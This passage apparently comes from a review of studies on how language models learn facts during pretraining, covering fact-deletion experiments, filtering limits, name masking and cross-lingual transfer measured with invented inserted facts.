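New correct answers made up for much of this. The researchers explain that deleting "Warsaw", for example, also removes a likely wrong answer for the Czech Republic, so the model can answer "Prague" instead. Some of the changes in both directions will be noise, because the researchers trained each model only once, and Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even when they repeated a training run exactly. A control like the one in SIFT would have shown how much of the change was noise.

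More than half of the learned facts survived the deletion, perhaps because the filter missed some statements of them or because the model can infer them. Christoph and colleagues give the same two explanations for their models' correct answers about facts with no matching sentence. Better annotation would reduce the number of missed statements. *LMEnt* provides a version of Wikipedia with about 400 million labelled mentions, including phrases such as "the team" where the text means the Buffalo Bills, so a filter could catch sentences that never use the name.

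The second problem, which even a perfect filter would not solve, is that a model can sometimes complete text that was not in its training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) lists passages that a model completed word for word after researchers had filtered them out of its training text. Many follow a pattern, such as consecutive dates, so the model could continue them without having memorised them.

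Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) took a more drastic approach in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replacing all names of people, places and organisations in the training text with placeholders such as "PERSON184". Without a supporting passage, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on this text scored 3.9% on LAMA, compared with 34.7% for the same model trained on the original text. However, they also masked the names in the questions. A model asked where PERSON184 was born can use neither a stored fact nor a cue from the name, so the lower score doesn't show which of the two the original model relied on.

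### One small model and one pair of languages

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared OLMo-7B's answers in 12 languages with its training text. The frequency of a fact predicted the answers least well in Catalan, French, Spanish and Turkish, which use the Latin alphabet. The researchers suggest that answers in these languages rely more on transfer from English. This may partly be because many names are spelled the same, so a model asked in French can give the English answer and be right. Persian is a hard case for transfer because it shares neither script nor much vocabulary with English.

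Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, tested both the size of the model and the role of the script by adding facts instead of deleting them. They invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and inserted each into the training text 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times per language. Models that had never seen the facts scored around chance, so this design largely avoids the problem of the floor. For languages A and B, the researchers then fitted

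accuracy in A = α + β_A × (exposures in A) + β_B × (exposures in B)

and reported β_B / β_A, averaged over both directions. It is the value of reading a fact in the other language relative to reading it in the language of the question. For English and Arabic, it was 0.9% with 360 million parameters and 5.9% with 7 billion. A larger model may therefore transfer more than the one Oji and colleagues used, but still not much.

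Gaber and colleagues also trained models on two copies of English that differed only in using separate sets of tokens. The score was about zero at both sizes. When each token shared half of its vector with its counterpart, the score rose to 82.7%. Separate tokens alone can therefore keep a fact learned in one language from being available in the other, which suggests that Persian's script accounts for much of the low transfer into it. Repeating the SIFT experiment with a language that shares many tokens with English, such as Spanish, would test this.
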